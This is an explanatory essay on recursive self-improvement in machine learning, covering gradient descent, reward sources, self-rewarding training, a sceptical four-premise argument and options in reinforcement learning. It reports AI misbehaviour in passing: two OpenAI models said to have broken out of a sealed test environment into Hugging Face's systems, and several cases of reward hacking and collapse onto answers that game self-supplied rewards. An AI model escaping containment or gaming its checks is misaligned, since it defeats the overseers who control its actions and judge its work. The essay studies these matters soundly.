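# Whether current machine learning systems can drive their own progress: rewards, data and continual learning

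## How do current systems learn, and what is the case that they cannot improve themselves?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. The best-known early version of the idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could do the same, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

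For decades, the idea that machines could improve themselves was hypothetical. It now applies to large language models, which people use every day. These models learn to continue text, which enables them to hold a conversation, write software or solve mathematical problems. Some researchers firmly deny that current systems can improve themselves. They argue that these systems learn from rewards that people specify, need enormous amounts of data, and lose old skills when they learn new ones, and that a system with these limitations could hardly drive its own progress.

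### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and passes on the sum in some altered form. A large model has billions of weights, which store what it has learned. Learning, in the narrow sense, means changing the weights.

The usual method for changing them is gradient descent. Developers choose a measure of error, the loss, which is high when the network's output is bad and low when it is good. For each weight the training program works out a slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. mlfz's *Optimizing with gradient descent*, a programming tutorial, has the rule in one line, which in words is:

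new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a toy model has to continue "the cat sat on the" with either "mat" or "moon". It has a single weight, w, and gives "mat" the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). The weight starts at 0, so the probability of "mat" is 0.5. The training text continues with "mat". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word, here 0.69. The slope of the loss is −(1 − 0.5) = −0.5, so with a step size of 1 the new weight is 0 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The probability of "mat" is now 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. A second step raises the weight to 0.88 and the probability to 0.71. Nobody gave the model a rule about cats. The weight rose because the text continued with "mat", and it would have fallen if the text had continued with "moon".

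Real training does this to every weight at once. *MicroGPT Visualized*, an online guide to building a very small language model, trains a network of 2,480 weights on a list of names. Each of the 1,000 training steps picks one name, computes all the slopes and nudges all the weights. Commercial models are trained in the same way on a much larger scale. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses billions or trillions of examples. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

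Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training makes it useful. Part of post-training is further gradient descent on a smaller set of chosen examples. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and training makes those followed by higher reward more likely. The reward is a number that measures how well the system did. It may come from human judgements about which of two answers is better, or from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a sum with the known result. Rewards from automatic checks are called verifiable rewards. The system's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action or word, and is also stored in the weights.

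Reinforcement learning matters more than it used to. Reasoning systems, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, learn to do so partly through reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger.

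After the developer releases the model, its weights stay fixed. When someone types a question, the computer runs the text through the network and reads off an answer, without computing slopes or taking the steps that changed the weights during training. The model can still adapt in a weaker way to whatever its input contains, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user who explains a project's conventions at the start of a conversation will usually get answers that follow them. This adaptation lasts only as long as the text stays in the input.

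Developers extend it by wrapping the model in other software, called scaffolding or a harness, which supplies tools and a memory. A model that pursues a goal in a loop with such tools is an agent. An agent working on a program might save a note to a file that the tests fail unless the database is running. The next day, the scaffolding puts the note back into the input, and the agent starts the database first. If the file is deleted, the lesson is lost, because it was never stored in the model's weights.

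Models are not completely fixed after release. Developers continue to fine-tune them and connect them to databases of recent facts, and a few companies update the weights from ordinary use. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, mentions two such models in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, both from Cursor, which makes a code editor. As Javed understands it, the company collects data from thousands or millions of users and then makes one update from the whole batch. The weights therefore change in a separate training run, and the model doesn't learn anything specific to a user while that user is working with it.

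### What "driving its own progress" can mean

The claim that a system improves itself can mean at least three different things, and people who disagree about it often have different meanings in mind. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 recent papers and complain that the field's terms "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" do not distinguish between very different ambitions. On their broad definition, a system improves itself when it takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, as judged by some evaluator (a test, a proof checker, a human judge).

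The system may improve only within one task. For example, a model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the fault. The second attempt is better than the first, but the weights have not changed, so the improvement is lost when the task ends unless the scaffolding saves notes or a library of procedures for later. Chen and colleagues place 393 papers under improvement during deployment. Much of that work is of this kind, although a growing group of 87 papers covers test-time training, in which the weights change while the system is in use.

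A system may also improve itself by changing its own weights. The model produces data, rewards or corrections that are used to train it further. In one common method, a model attempts many problems with its reasoning written out, is trained on the attempts that reach the right answer, and then repeats the process. The survey counts 340 papers on training of this general kind. The gains persist because they are in the weights, but they can be no better than the signal used to select the data.

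Lastly, the system may produce a better successor. It does some of the work of AI research, such as proposing a training method, writing the code or running the experiments, and this results in a different model that outperforms it. Chen and colleagues count 139 papers on automated research and observe that improvement there compounds "across systems, not within one". Good also had this kind of improvement in mind, since his ultraintelligent machine designs other machines and need never alter itself. Producing another model is not enough. In distillation, for example, a student model trains on the outputs of a stronger teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this cannot directly advance the state of the art, because the teacher has to exist already.

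A model might improve its answers without learning anything in the narrow sense, just as a pupil can correct every mistake in tonight's homework and remember none of it next week. Such a model might still help to build a better one, just as a chess coach who no longer improves at the game may still train a champion.

The word "own" is ambiguous too. Chen and colleagues also sort systems by who or what checks the improvement. In the first arrangement, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal does the checking, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In the third, the system generates, checks and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly everything in their survey belongs to the second. Someone who denies that AI can drive its own progress may therefore mean that it cannot improve itself at all, or only that it cannot do so unsupervised. The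 latter claim is much easier to defend.

### The argument in four premises

The case against self-improvement, put as tightly as its defenders' various reasons allow, runs like this:

1. Learning from reward pursues only goals that others specify. A system that learns in this way cannot set its own subgoals, the intermediate aims that help to reach a larger one.
2. Such a system cannot pursue goals for which training data are lacking.
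3. Learning new things destroys old ones. The system therefore cannot accumulate learned subsystems and reuse them to learn more.
4. Self-improvement requires all three abilities: setting subgoals, pursuing goals without ready-made data, and accumulating what has been learned.

Therefore, such a system cannot improve itself.

The argument is valid. Premises 1 to 3 are that current systems lack, respectively, the ability to set subgoals, the ability to pursue goals without ready-made data, and the ability to retain and reuse skills. Premise 4 is that self-improvement requires all three abilities. If these premises are true, current systems cannot improve themselves.

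Given premise 4, the absence of any one ability is enough to establish the conclusion, so the argument has more premises than it needs. If an opponent shows that networks need not forget, premise 3 fails, but the conclusion still follows from premise 4 and either of the first two. The opponent must therefore refute either all of the first three premises or premise 4. Without premise 4, the argument is only a list of weaknesses, and many things improve despite weaknesses. Even a slight overstatement in premise 4 would matter, for example if a system with two of the abilities could work around the lack of the third.

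Some of the premises contain more than one claim. Premise 1 goes from the claim that others set the system's goals to the claim that they also set its subgoals. These are separate claims, since an architect working to a client's commission can still decide alone to survey the site before drawing anything. Premise 4 requires only the ability to set subgoals. In premise 2, "training data are lacking" may mean that nobody has recorded examples of success for the system to imitate, or that the system has no way to get any relevant experience. Premise 3 goes from the fact that new training damages old skills to the conclusion that skills cannot accumulate, which assumes that the skills are stored in the same weights that new training changes.

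The ambiguity of "self-improvement" also affects premise 4. If the term means changing one's own weights for the better, a model clearly needs to keep its old skills, since a model that loses one skill for every skill it gains has not improved overall. If it means doing better within one task, no weights change, so no skills are lost. If it means producing a better successor, one has to ask which abilities the maker needs, as distinct from those the successor needs. A proof that self-improvement is impossible in one of these senses would not rule out the other two. The argument works only if "self-improvement" means the same thing in premise 4 as in the conclusion.

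The word "cannot" can be read in two ways. On a modest reading, the premises mean that the ways developers now train, release and run their models don't supply the three abilities. On a strong reading, they mean that no neural network that learns from reward will ever have those abilities, however well it is engineered. Examining current systems can support the modest reading, but the findings may go out of date. In 1900, for example, no aeroplane could carry a pilot across the English Channel, but in 1909 one did. The strong reading would not go out of date, but it needs a reason of principle, and a single reward-trained system with the missing ability would refute it.

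Experiments in which present-day networks forget are evidence about present-day networks. If premises 1 to 3 are true only of today's methods, then so is the conclusion, and the argument doesn't show whether the next few years of research will change that.

### Who argues in this way

The premises are spread over several authors, none of whom sets out all four in quite this form.

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity". The singularity usually means the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself too fast for people to predict or control. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, reply that today's AI "cannot make itself smarter", mainly because a model's weights do not change while it is in use. Two OpenAI models had just broken out of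 a sealed test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, but Riemer and Peter point out that the models learned nothing from this, because their weights were the same afterwards. To make them smarter, Riemer and Peter argue, OpenAI would have to train them again, which takes fresh data selected by people, a huge number of specialised chips and a great deal of energy.

Riemer and Peter also hold something close to premise 1. They say that an AI model acts on goals that people give it. Even in an agent, the goal is outside the model, and the scaffolding has to supply it again at every cycle. They concede that models help to generate training data, tune prompts and write the software around themselves, but they count this as part of a loop that people start. The article is therefore mainly about weights. It mentions successors only in that concession and doesn't discuss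 forgetting.

In *The AI Race*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Sublime (2024) makes a longer case, with some mathematics, that current neural networks are a poor basis for artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can. One objection, which is close to premise 1, concerns the objective function, the formula that training optimises. Somebody has to find this formula, it must have a slope for gradient descent to follow, and for many tasks nobody knows the best answer to score attempts against.

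Sublime's most direct argument about self-improvement represents all the problems in a field as a line. The training examples cover one stretch of the line, and after training the system can handle a stretch that is narrower, the same, or wider. Sublime calls this change L. It is negative when the system fails even on its own examples, zero when it handles those and nothing else, and positive when it generalises. A system with a positive L could work on problems in the wider stretch, train on the results, and so widen the stretch again. Game-playing programs that learn by playing against themselves do something similar. Sublime argues that this process cannot go on without end because, for a fixed architecture and a fixed field, L tends to zero as the number of examples grows, so each round adds less than the last and progress stops. The paper lists this limit among the known properties of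 L but does not derive it.

Sublime thinks a system can't avoid the problem by changing its architecture, the layout of its layers and units, because a changed network has to train again from scratch. That isn't forgetting in the sense of premise 3, but what the system learned before still doesn't carry over. The title refers to "current" architectures, but in the text Sublime expects deep learning to dominate for decades and extends the conclusions to most future systems. The claim therefore falls between the modest and strong readings, nearer the strong one.

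*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay by the forum writer Yarrow, is the closest match to the whole list. Three of its six unsolved problems correspond to premises 1 to 3. Hierarchical planning means breaking a task into nested smaller ones. Making a sandwich, for example, includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. Data efficiency means learning from a few examples. Continual learning means that a system goes on learning after training ends. Yarrow calls the idea of artificial general intelligence inventing itself "an impossibility", because people must first invent a system that is able to invent. Despite the word "impossibility", this reason supports only the modest reading and not the strong one, because it leaves open what would happen once people had built such a system.

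Sutton and Javed are the clearest case of the modest reading, and both are enthusiasts for reinforcement learning. Sutton says of language models in use, "Their weights never change." Javed asks who would generate new training data if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on vacation. Javed thinks people still decide which data are good, so the process can go no faster than human expertise allows. Javed also accepts that a naive update from a single new example destroys what a network has already learned. But in the same Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm, and the two have founded a company to build systems that learn continually from their own experience. They think premises 2 and 3 describe a mistake in how the industry builds its models, which a better kind of learning from reward would fix.

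### The bootstrap fallacy

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field of AI its name, listed self-improvement among seven aspects of the problem to study. Half a century later, Hall (2007) reported in *Self-improving AI* that many researchers had come to regard the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as a mistake, which they called the "bootstrap fallacy".

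The sceptics had reached this view by trying to build programs that learn. Programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area their makers had marked out in advance, and more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. The two that came closest were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which used rules of thumb to search for interesting new concepts. Both seemed to work well for a while and then stalled. On the sceptics' behalf, Hall adds an argument of principle that any learner needs some built-in bias about what to expect. The bias that makes it quick also makes it narrow, so a learner quick enough to be useful will have a limited range.

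Hall makes the same distinction between the modest and the strong reading. Hall writes that it is "unequivocally true of many specific learning machines" that their self-improvement ran out, but that the interesting question is whether this is true of all possible ones. Hall answers no, citing the scientific community. Individual scientists get stuck in their habits and then die, but science as a whole has kept learning through repeated changes of framework, with no upper limit in sight. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and have them work together as a scientific community does.

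Other sceptics question how far and how fast self-improvement would go. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that artificial systems may come close to human intelligence, and doubts only that self-improvement would then accelerate and keep accelerating. Good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances. The four premises, by contrast, are meant to show that self-improvement cannot start at all, so one could accept either argument and reject the other. Hall comes close to doing so, holding that unlimited self-improvement is possible but that any takeoff would be slower than people had imagined, because the machines would first have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community.

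## Where do rewards come from, and can a system supply its own?

Premise 1 begins with the claim that a system trained by reward pursues only goals that others specify. The reward is a number, and training works the same way whatever produces it. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on what can produce a useful reward, and whether the system itself can.

### One step of reinforcement learning

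Suppose a developer trains a language model on mathematical problems with known answers, using a common method called group relative policy optimisation. The model first writes a group of answers to one problem, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A checker gives each answer a reward, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group as a whole:

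advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With 8 attempts and 2 successes, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures the rewards' spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

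A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rare. If 7 of the 8 attempts had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of +0.38, and the single failure would have −2.65. If all 8 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This arithmetic does not depend on the answers being correct. If a faulty checker gave 1s to wrong answers, the same steps would train the model to produce them.

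### What produces the score

The most direct source of reward is a person who rates the system's answers. A training run can need far more ratings than people can supply, so developers often collect a limited number and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. The reward model only imitates the raters, and training tends to push the system toward answers where the imitation is poor. Chen and colleagues' survey cites experiments in which the true quality of a model's answers rose at first and then fell as training against a reward model continued.

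Developers can also ask a language model to grade the answers. According to the same survey, such judges agree with people about 80% of the time. They also tend to favour long answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers.

Verifiable rewards come from automatic checkers and don't depend on opinion. A proof checker, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows logically.

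The easiest reward to obtain is the model's own confidence. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability the model gives its own answer. An answer with probability 0.5 scores −0.69 and one with probability 0.1 scores −2.30, so training favours answers the model was already likely to give.

Chen and colleagues rank these signals by reliability. Proof checkers and other formal verifiers come first, because they cannot accept a false result. Running code comes second, since a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Reward models and model judges are third, and the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers is last. The less reliable signals cover more tasks. A proof checker can mark only formal proofs, while a model's confidence is available for anything it writes, including poems.

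The survey finds that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking. The strongest results come from systems that search for better programs and score each one by running it, and some of the weakest come from systems that write whole scientific papers. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". Part of the pattern may come from how improvement is measured, because it is easiest to demonstrate where there is a good checker.

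The Mirror Loop study, which they describe, is less open to that objection. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single verification step in the third round was enough to make it rise again.

*Veritas* (2026), a paper on using AI to write checkers, points out that the checkers in published benchmarks contain flaws even after costly expert review. A system that improves itself against a flawed checker gets better at exploiting the flaw, which is called reward gaming or reward hacking. For example, if a sorting program is tested only on lists of three numbers, it can earn full reward even if it fails on longer lists. The AI-written checkers in *Veritas* erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions.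 This wastes good attempts, but it is safer than rewarding a wrong solution, which trains the system to repeat the mistake.

A sound checker does not guarantee steady progress either. Chen and colleagues cite a study of training on programming tasks with a pass-or-fail reward, in which the success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The reward was correct throughout, so the collapse must have come from how training used it.

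### When a model scores itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, write several answers to each request and grade them. They then trained it to prefer the answers it had graded higher. After three rounds, the model was better at grading answers and ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions.

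Such gains tend to run out quickly. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran two similar methods for three rounds, and both scored lower in the third. Reusing the same requests in every round may have contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives another reason, which is that if the judge doesn't improve along with the model being trained, its feedback stops being informative and the model learns to game it. A later method, meta-rewarding, therefore trains the judge as well, by having the model grade its own judgments.

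Mathematics allows a sharper test, because researchers can hide the right answers from the model and use them afterwards to check what it learned. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. At each training step, the model answered each of 16 problems 32 times. The most common answer to a problem counted as correct, so an attempt earned a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a second model in the usual way, with the true answers.

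At first the self-trained model kept pace with the model trained on true answers. On each of three training sets, its best score on unseen competition problems was about double its starting score, and on two of the sets it matched the other model. On the third and hardest set, which had 17,398 problems, it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the score that training with true answers eventually reached. Its score then fell sharply while its reward rose sharply, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. As Shafayat and colleagues point out, this maximizes the reward, since 32 identical answers always agree.

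*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another model doing this. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, the model earned full reward for giving 0 as its final answer to two questions. In one, it had correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in the other, it had derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel.

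Stopping early avoids the collapse, but someone needs a few true answers to know when to stop. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether better engineering could prevent the collapse. They trained a small model with five rewards based on its confidence or the agreement among its own answers, and tuned the settings for each. Nearly every run improved and then deteriorated, and even the most stable configuration collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How the model failed depended on the reward. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words, which favours short answers, and the answers became too brief. With two others, which averaged uncertainty over the words, the model padded its text with repetition.

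Their explanation is that these rewards can only sharpen preferences that the model already has. Under majority voting, let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. Training that ran to completion against one round's votes, with a penalty for straying from the starting model, would change this to

new p = p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

where k is a number greater than 1 that depends on the size of the penalty. In effect, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by k. If k is 2, an answer that begins at 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, and goes on towards certainty. Real training covers only part of this distance at each step, but in the same direction. The formula contains no term for whether the answer is right. When He and colleagues trained on 25 single problems, one at a time, the model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only 3 cases.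 In the other 22 it just became surer of what it already believed.

Sharpening is still useful when a model is right more often than it is confident. Training on 32 or 128 problems never led to collapse, while training on 512 or more did. The model improved on competition problems even when almost all the majority answers to its 32 training problems were wrong. Rewarding wrong answers can't have taught it new mathematics. More likely, training made the model favor its most likely answers more strongly in general, which helps on any problem where those answers are correct.

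How the training uses the signal also matters. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found that a model trained to maximise its own certainty directly soon collapsed, but that training stayed stable when certainty was used only to weight answers relative to one another, as advantages do. The same measure was among the slowest to degrade in experiments by He and colleagues. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a study of majority voting, concludes from the literature that it "remains unsettled" when such training works.

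One self-supplied reward did much better. In the puzzle Countdown, a player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only a line of arithmetic. He et al. had models propose solutions and then judge, in a separate step, whether each was correct. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but they then recovered and the true success rate kept rising. So a model can supply its own reward if it checks answers more reliably than it finds them. Countdown is a favourable case because its answers are easy to check, whereas checking a business plan or a theory of history may be as hard as writing one.

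### Is reward enough?

A system whose reward is set by someone else might still develop abilities that nobody specified. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that only seeks to avoid hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to find them again and some social skill to keep other squirrels from stealing them. A robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean might have to learn language, because conversation helps it predict the next mess. The paper's best real example is AlphaZero, a program whose only reward in the game of Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, though neither was directly rewarded.

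Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that rewards can represent every goal. Theirs concerns what an agent learns while pursuing any one goal in a rich enough world. They also conjecture that powerful agents could reach artificial general intelligence by learning through trial and error.

The replies attack different parts of the proposal. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says it rests on repeated assertion. The charge of vagueness has some merit, because one can describe almost any successful behaviour afterwards as the pursuit of some reward. AlphaZero is better evidence, since its makers fixed the reward in advance, but Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which tasks in a kitchen lack. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces the idea to radical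 behaviourism and economists' picture of people as maximisers of gain, and argues that reward cannot account for knowledge, language or social intelligence.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, objects to representing reward as a single number. It disputes their view that methods that keep several objectives separate are solutions for special cases. If a kitchen robot's reward added a score for cleanliness to a score for safety, a spotless kitchen with a hazard in it could earn the same total as a safe one with crumbs on the floor.

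In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove a limit on the older hypothesis. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier, and they show that some tasks can't be expressed with such a reward. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a robot shuttles between rooms A and B and shows a red or a blue light in each. Its task is to use a different colour in each room, and either arrangement is acceptable. Suppose the rewards for red and blue are w and x in room A, and y and z in room B. The two acceptable arrangements then earn w + z and x + y on each round trip, and the two unacceptable ones earn w + y and x + z. Each pair adds up to w + x + y + z, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable arrangements earn more than both unacceptable ones.

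Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks for each setting of small artificial environments, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a reward or reports that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which a suitable reward exists for three important classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks in which the agent should avoid risk.

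The theorem limits reward-trained systems less than it may seem to. The robot's owner can set w and z to 1 and the others to 0, and the robot will show red in A and blue in B, which is acceptable. The owner only loses the ability to express that the other arrangement is just as good. A reward that depended on history could express that too, if the robot received it whenever its light differed from the last one. Abel and colleagues leave such rewards aside because they are harder to learn from in general. But in the training step described earlier, the checker receives the model's whole answer, so the restriction hardly applies. The theorem also concerns only which goals a reward can express, not who has to supply the reward.

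Alexander's *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* comes closest to addressing self-improvement. Alexander argues that if reward is enough for general intelligence, some reward must be able to teach an agent to design other agents, because people can design reinforcement learning agents and a general intelligence should be able to do whatever people can. Alexander doesn't count an agent updating its own behaviour as design, so the argument is about agents designing successors.

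Alexander then describes an environment that might provide such a reward:

1. The environment picks a random number, k.
2. The parent agent has k keystrokes in which to write the code of a child agent, with a proof that the code really is an agent and will never get stuck in an endless loop.
3. A measure, f, scores how good the child is.
4. The parent receives that score as its reward, and the process repeats.

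The fixed number of keystrokes stops the parent from collecting quick rewards by producing trivial children. The difficult part is f, which has to combine performance across many environments because an agent that excels at chess may be useless in a kitchen. No computer can calculate the best-known proposed measure of this kind exactly, though approximations exist. Alexander says that if present-day agents produced good children in this environment, AI research would in a sense be automatic, but doubts that they would.

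This is a demand for evidence, not a proof of impossibility. Alexander recommends it to sceptics as a more defensible position than "computers will never master Go", and takes no side on whether computers will learn to design such agents. The dispute also depends on the source of the reward, because everything in the scheme except f is ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer who could measure whether one AI system is better than another could reward a model for building the better one. How well AI researchers can measure this is a practical question.

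### Rewards from measured consequences

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn from the effects of their actions, using what they call grounded rewards. At present, a person or model judge usually grades an answer before anyone has acted on it. An unfamiliar but excellent idea may then get a low mark, so the system can't go far beyond what its judges already understand. With grounded rewards, an agent that helps someone get fitter might learn from the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user would still state the goal and say how satisfied they were, and a second network would learn from this how much weight to give each measurement.

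So far this describes a minority of systems. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) includes a census of 45 self-improving agents published between 2022 and August 2026. In 31 of them, improvement depended on a target that a machine could check against a fixed standard, such as a test suite or an answer key. The other 14 used an open target, such as a reward from the environment or a real-world outcome. Sutton and Javed founded a company to try to go further, and the Cursor models that Javed describes already learn from data on ordinary use.

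Measured consequences are harder to dispute than a judge's opinion, but someone still has to choose what to measure, and that choice can be a poor one. For example, shaking a step counter raises the count without making anyone fitter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that any objective developers can write down is a stand-in for what they want. It argues that optimising the objective hard enough is likely to stop serving what they want, and that nobody can tell beforehand when this will happen.

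Maier and colleagues add that training doesn't reliably instil even the written objective. For example, a network trained to recognise insects from nature photographs may rely on the leaves behind them, and then fail when an insect sits on something else. This counts against premise 1 in an unwelcome way, because a reward-trained system can end up pursuing something nobody specified if the training data didn't distinguish it from the intended goal.

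### Evolved drives

People don't choose their basic rewards either. Nobody decides that sugar should taste good or that burns should hurt. Silver and colleagues define an agent so narrowly that its body counts as part of the environment. Under that definition, a squirrel's hunger is an outside reward, just as a test score is.

Alexander resists the comparison because evolution involves no rewards, only the survival of some mutations and not others. There is no clear score either, since a mutation that makes an animal more fertile but less tolerant of heat can look like a success for many generations, until a heat wave kills all the descendants. Alexander also doubts that humans are literally reinforcement learning agents, partly because it is unclear where in the body the reward would arise.

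These objections are reasons not to call evolution a trainer, but evolution still built people's drives, and people didn't choose them. If unchosen basic rewards made self-improvement impossible, people could not improve themselves, and neither could the scientific community, which Hall offers as the model of open-ended learning. So the fact that somebody else set a system's reward doesn't show that the system can't improve itself.

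Eating relieves an animal's hunger, but being confident that it has eaten does not. People get signals of this kind all day, in every sort of activity, without anyone building a checker first, while a language model in training gets them only where developers have connected it to something that can prove it wrong. People also game their rewards, for instance with artificial sweeteners, but someone who eats only sweeteners soon gets hungry. The models that answered 0 to every question had nothing comparable to correct them.

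A system needs an outside source of correction that does not simply repeat its own judgements, but that source need not be a person. In mathematics, a proof checker is enough, and it can run indefinitely. For work that no machine can check, people still have to supply the judgement, so the sceptics' claim holds there for current systems. Chen and colleagues describe a further dependence that even a perfect checker would not remove. A system may keep genuinely improving at a task that is no longer worth doing, and no score on the task will show that it has lost its value.

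## Can reward-trained systems set their own subgoals and choose their own problems?

A system may set its own subgoals even if someone else supplies its goal, as a client does for an architect. If it does, premise 1 is false. Choosing which goals are worth pursuing is a different ability. A system without it would depend on people to keep finding worthwhile problems for it, so the sceptics could be partly right even if premise 1 is false.

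### Options

Reinforcement learning has a formal tool for pursuing subgoals, called an option, which is a reusable course of action. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, define an option by three parts:

- a start set, which lists the situations in which the agent may begin the option
- a policy, which picks each action while the option runs
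- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of ending the option in each situation

"Leave this room by the door" could be an option. Its start set is every square of the room, its policy moves the agent towards the door, and its stopping rule ends the option with probability 1 at the doorway and 0 everywhere else.

*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) uses a small world of two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. It starts in one room and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Each step in part of the first room gives a reward of −1, so the best route goes around that part. It takes 18 moves, 12 to the doorway and 6 more to the goal. An agent that has only single moves makes 18 decisions along this route. If it also has an option that takes it to the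 doorway, it makes 7, one to start the option and six afterwards. With another option that runs from the doorway to the goal, it would make 2.

Shorter plans are easier to find. Four choices at each of 18 decisions allow about 69 billion sequences, while five choices at each of 7 decisions allow only 78,125. Practical planners don't try every sequence, but shorter plans still help them. They also make fewer errors when they predict the result of one long action instead of many short ones.

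Options also have drawbacks. An option for opening doors may fail on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push. More seriously, Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering good options can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly. Discovering options is worthwhile only if the agent reuses them on many tasks or can get them easily from existing knowledge.

### Learning options from the task's reward

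A person could write the doorway option in the two-room example by hand, but the sceptics' claim is about whether a system can come up with it. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) presents a method in which the developer chooses only the number of options. Training then uses only the task's reward to adjust each option's policy and stopping rule, as well as the higher-level policy that picks among the options.

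To train a stopping rule, the program compares two estimates of future reward each time the agent arrives somewhere new:

advantage of continuing = value of continuing the option − value of choosing again

Training makes the option more likely to stop there if the advantage is negative and less likely if it is positive.

Bacon and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. After 1,000 attempts they moved the goal, and the agent with options recovered faster than two agents that used only single moves. The options tended to end near doorways, although nobody had told the system that doorways were important. The method also learned to play four Atari video games with eight options each, and it outscored DQN, a well-known earlier system without options, in three of them.

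So reward for a task can produce something like subgoals that nobody specified. But the options also tended to get shorter as training went on, until many lasted only a single step. This follows from the formula. An agent that always picks the best option can, when it chooses again, pick the one it is already following, so choosing again is never worth less than continuing. The advantage of continuing is therefore zero or negative, and training pushes only towards stopping.

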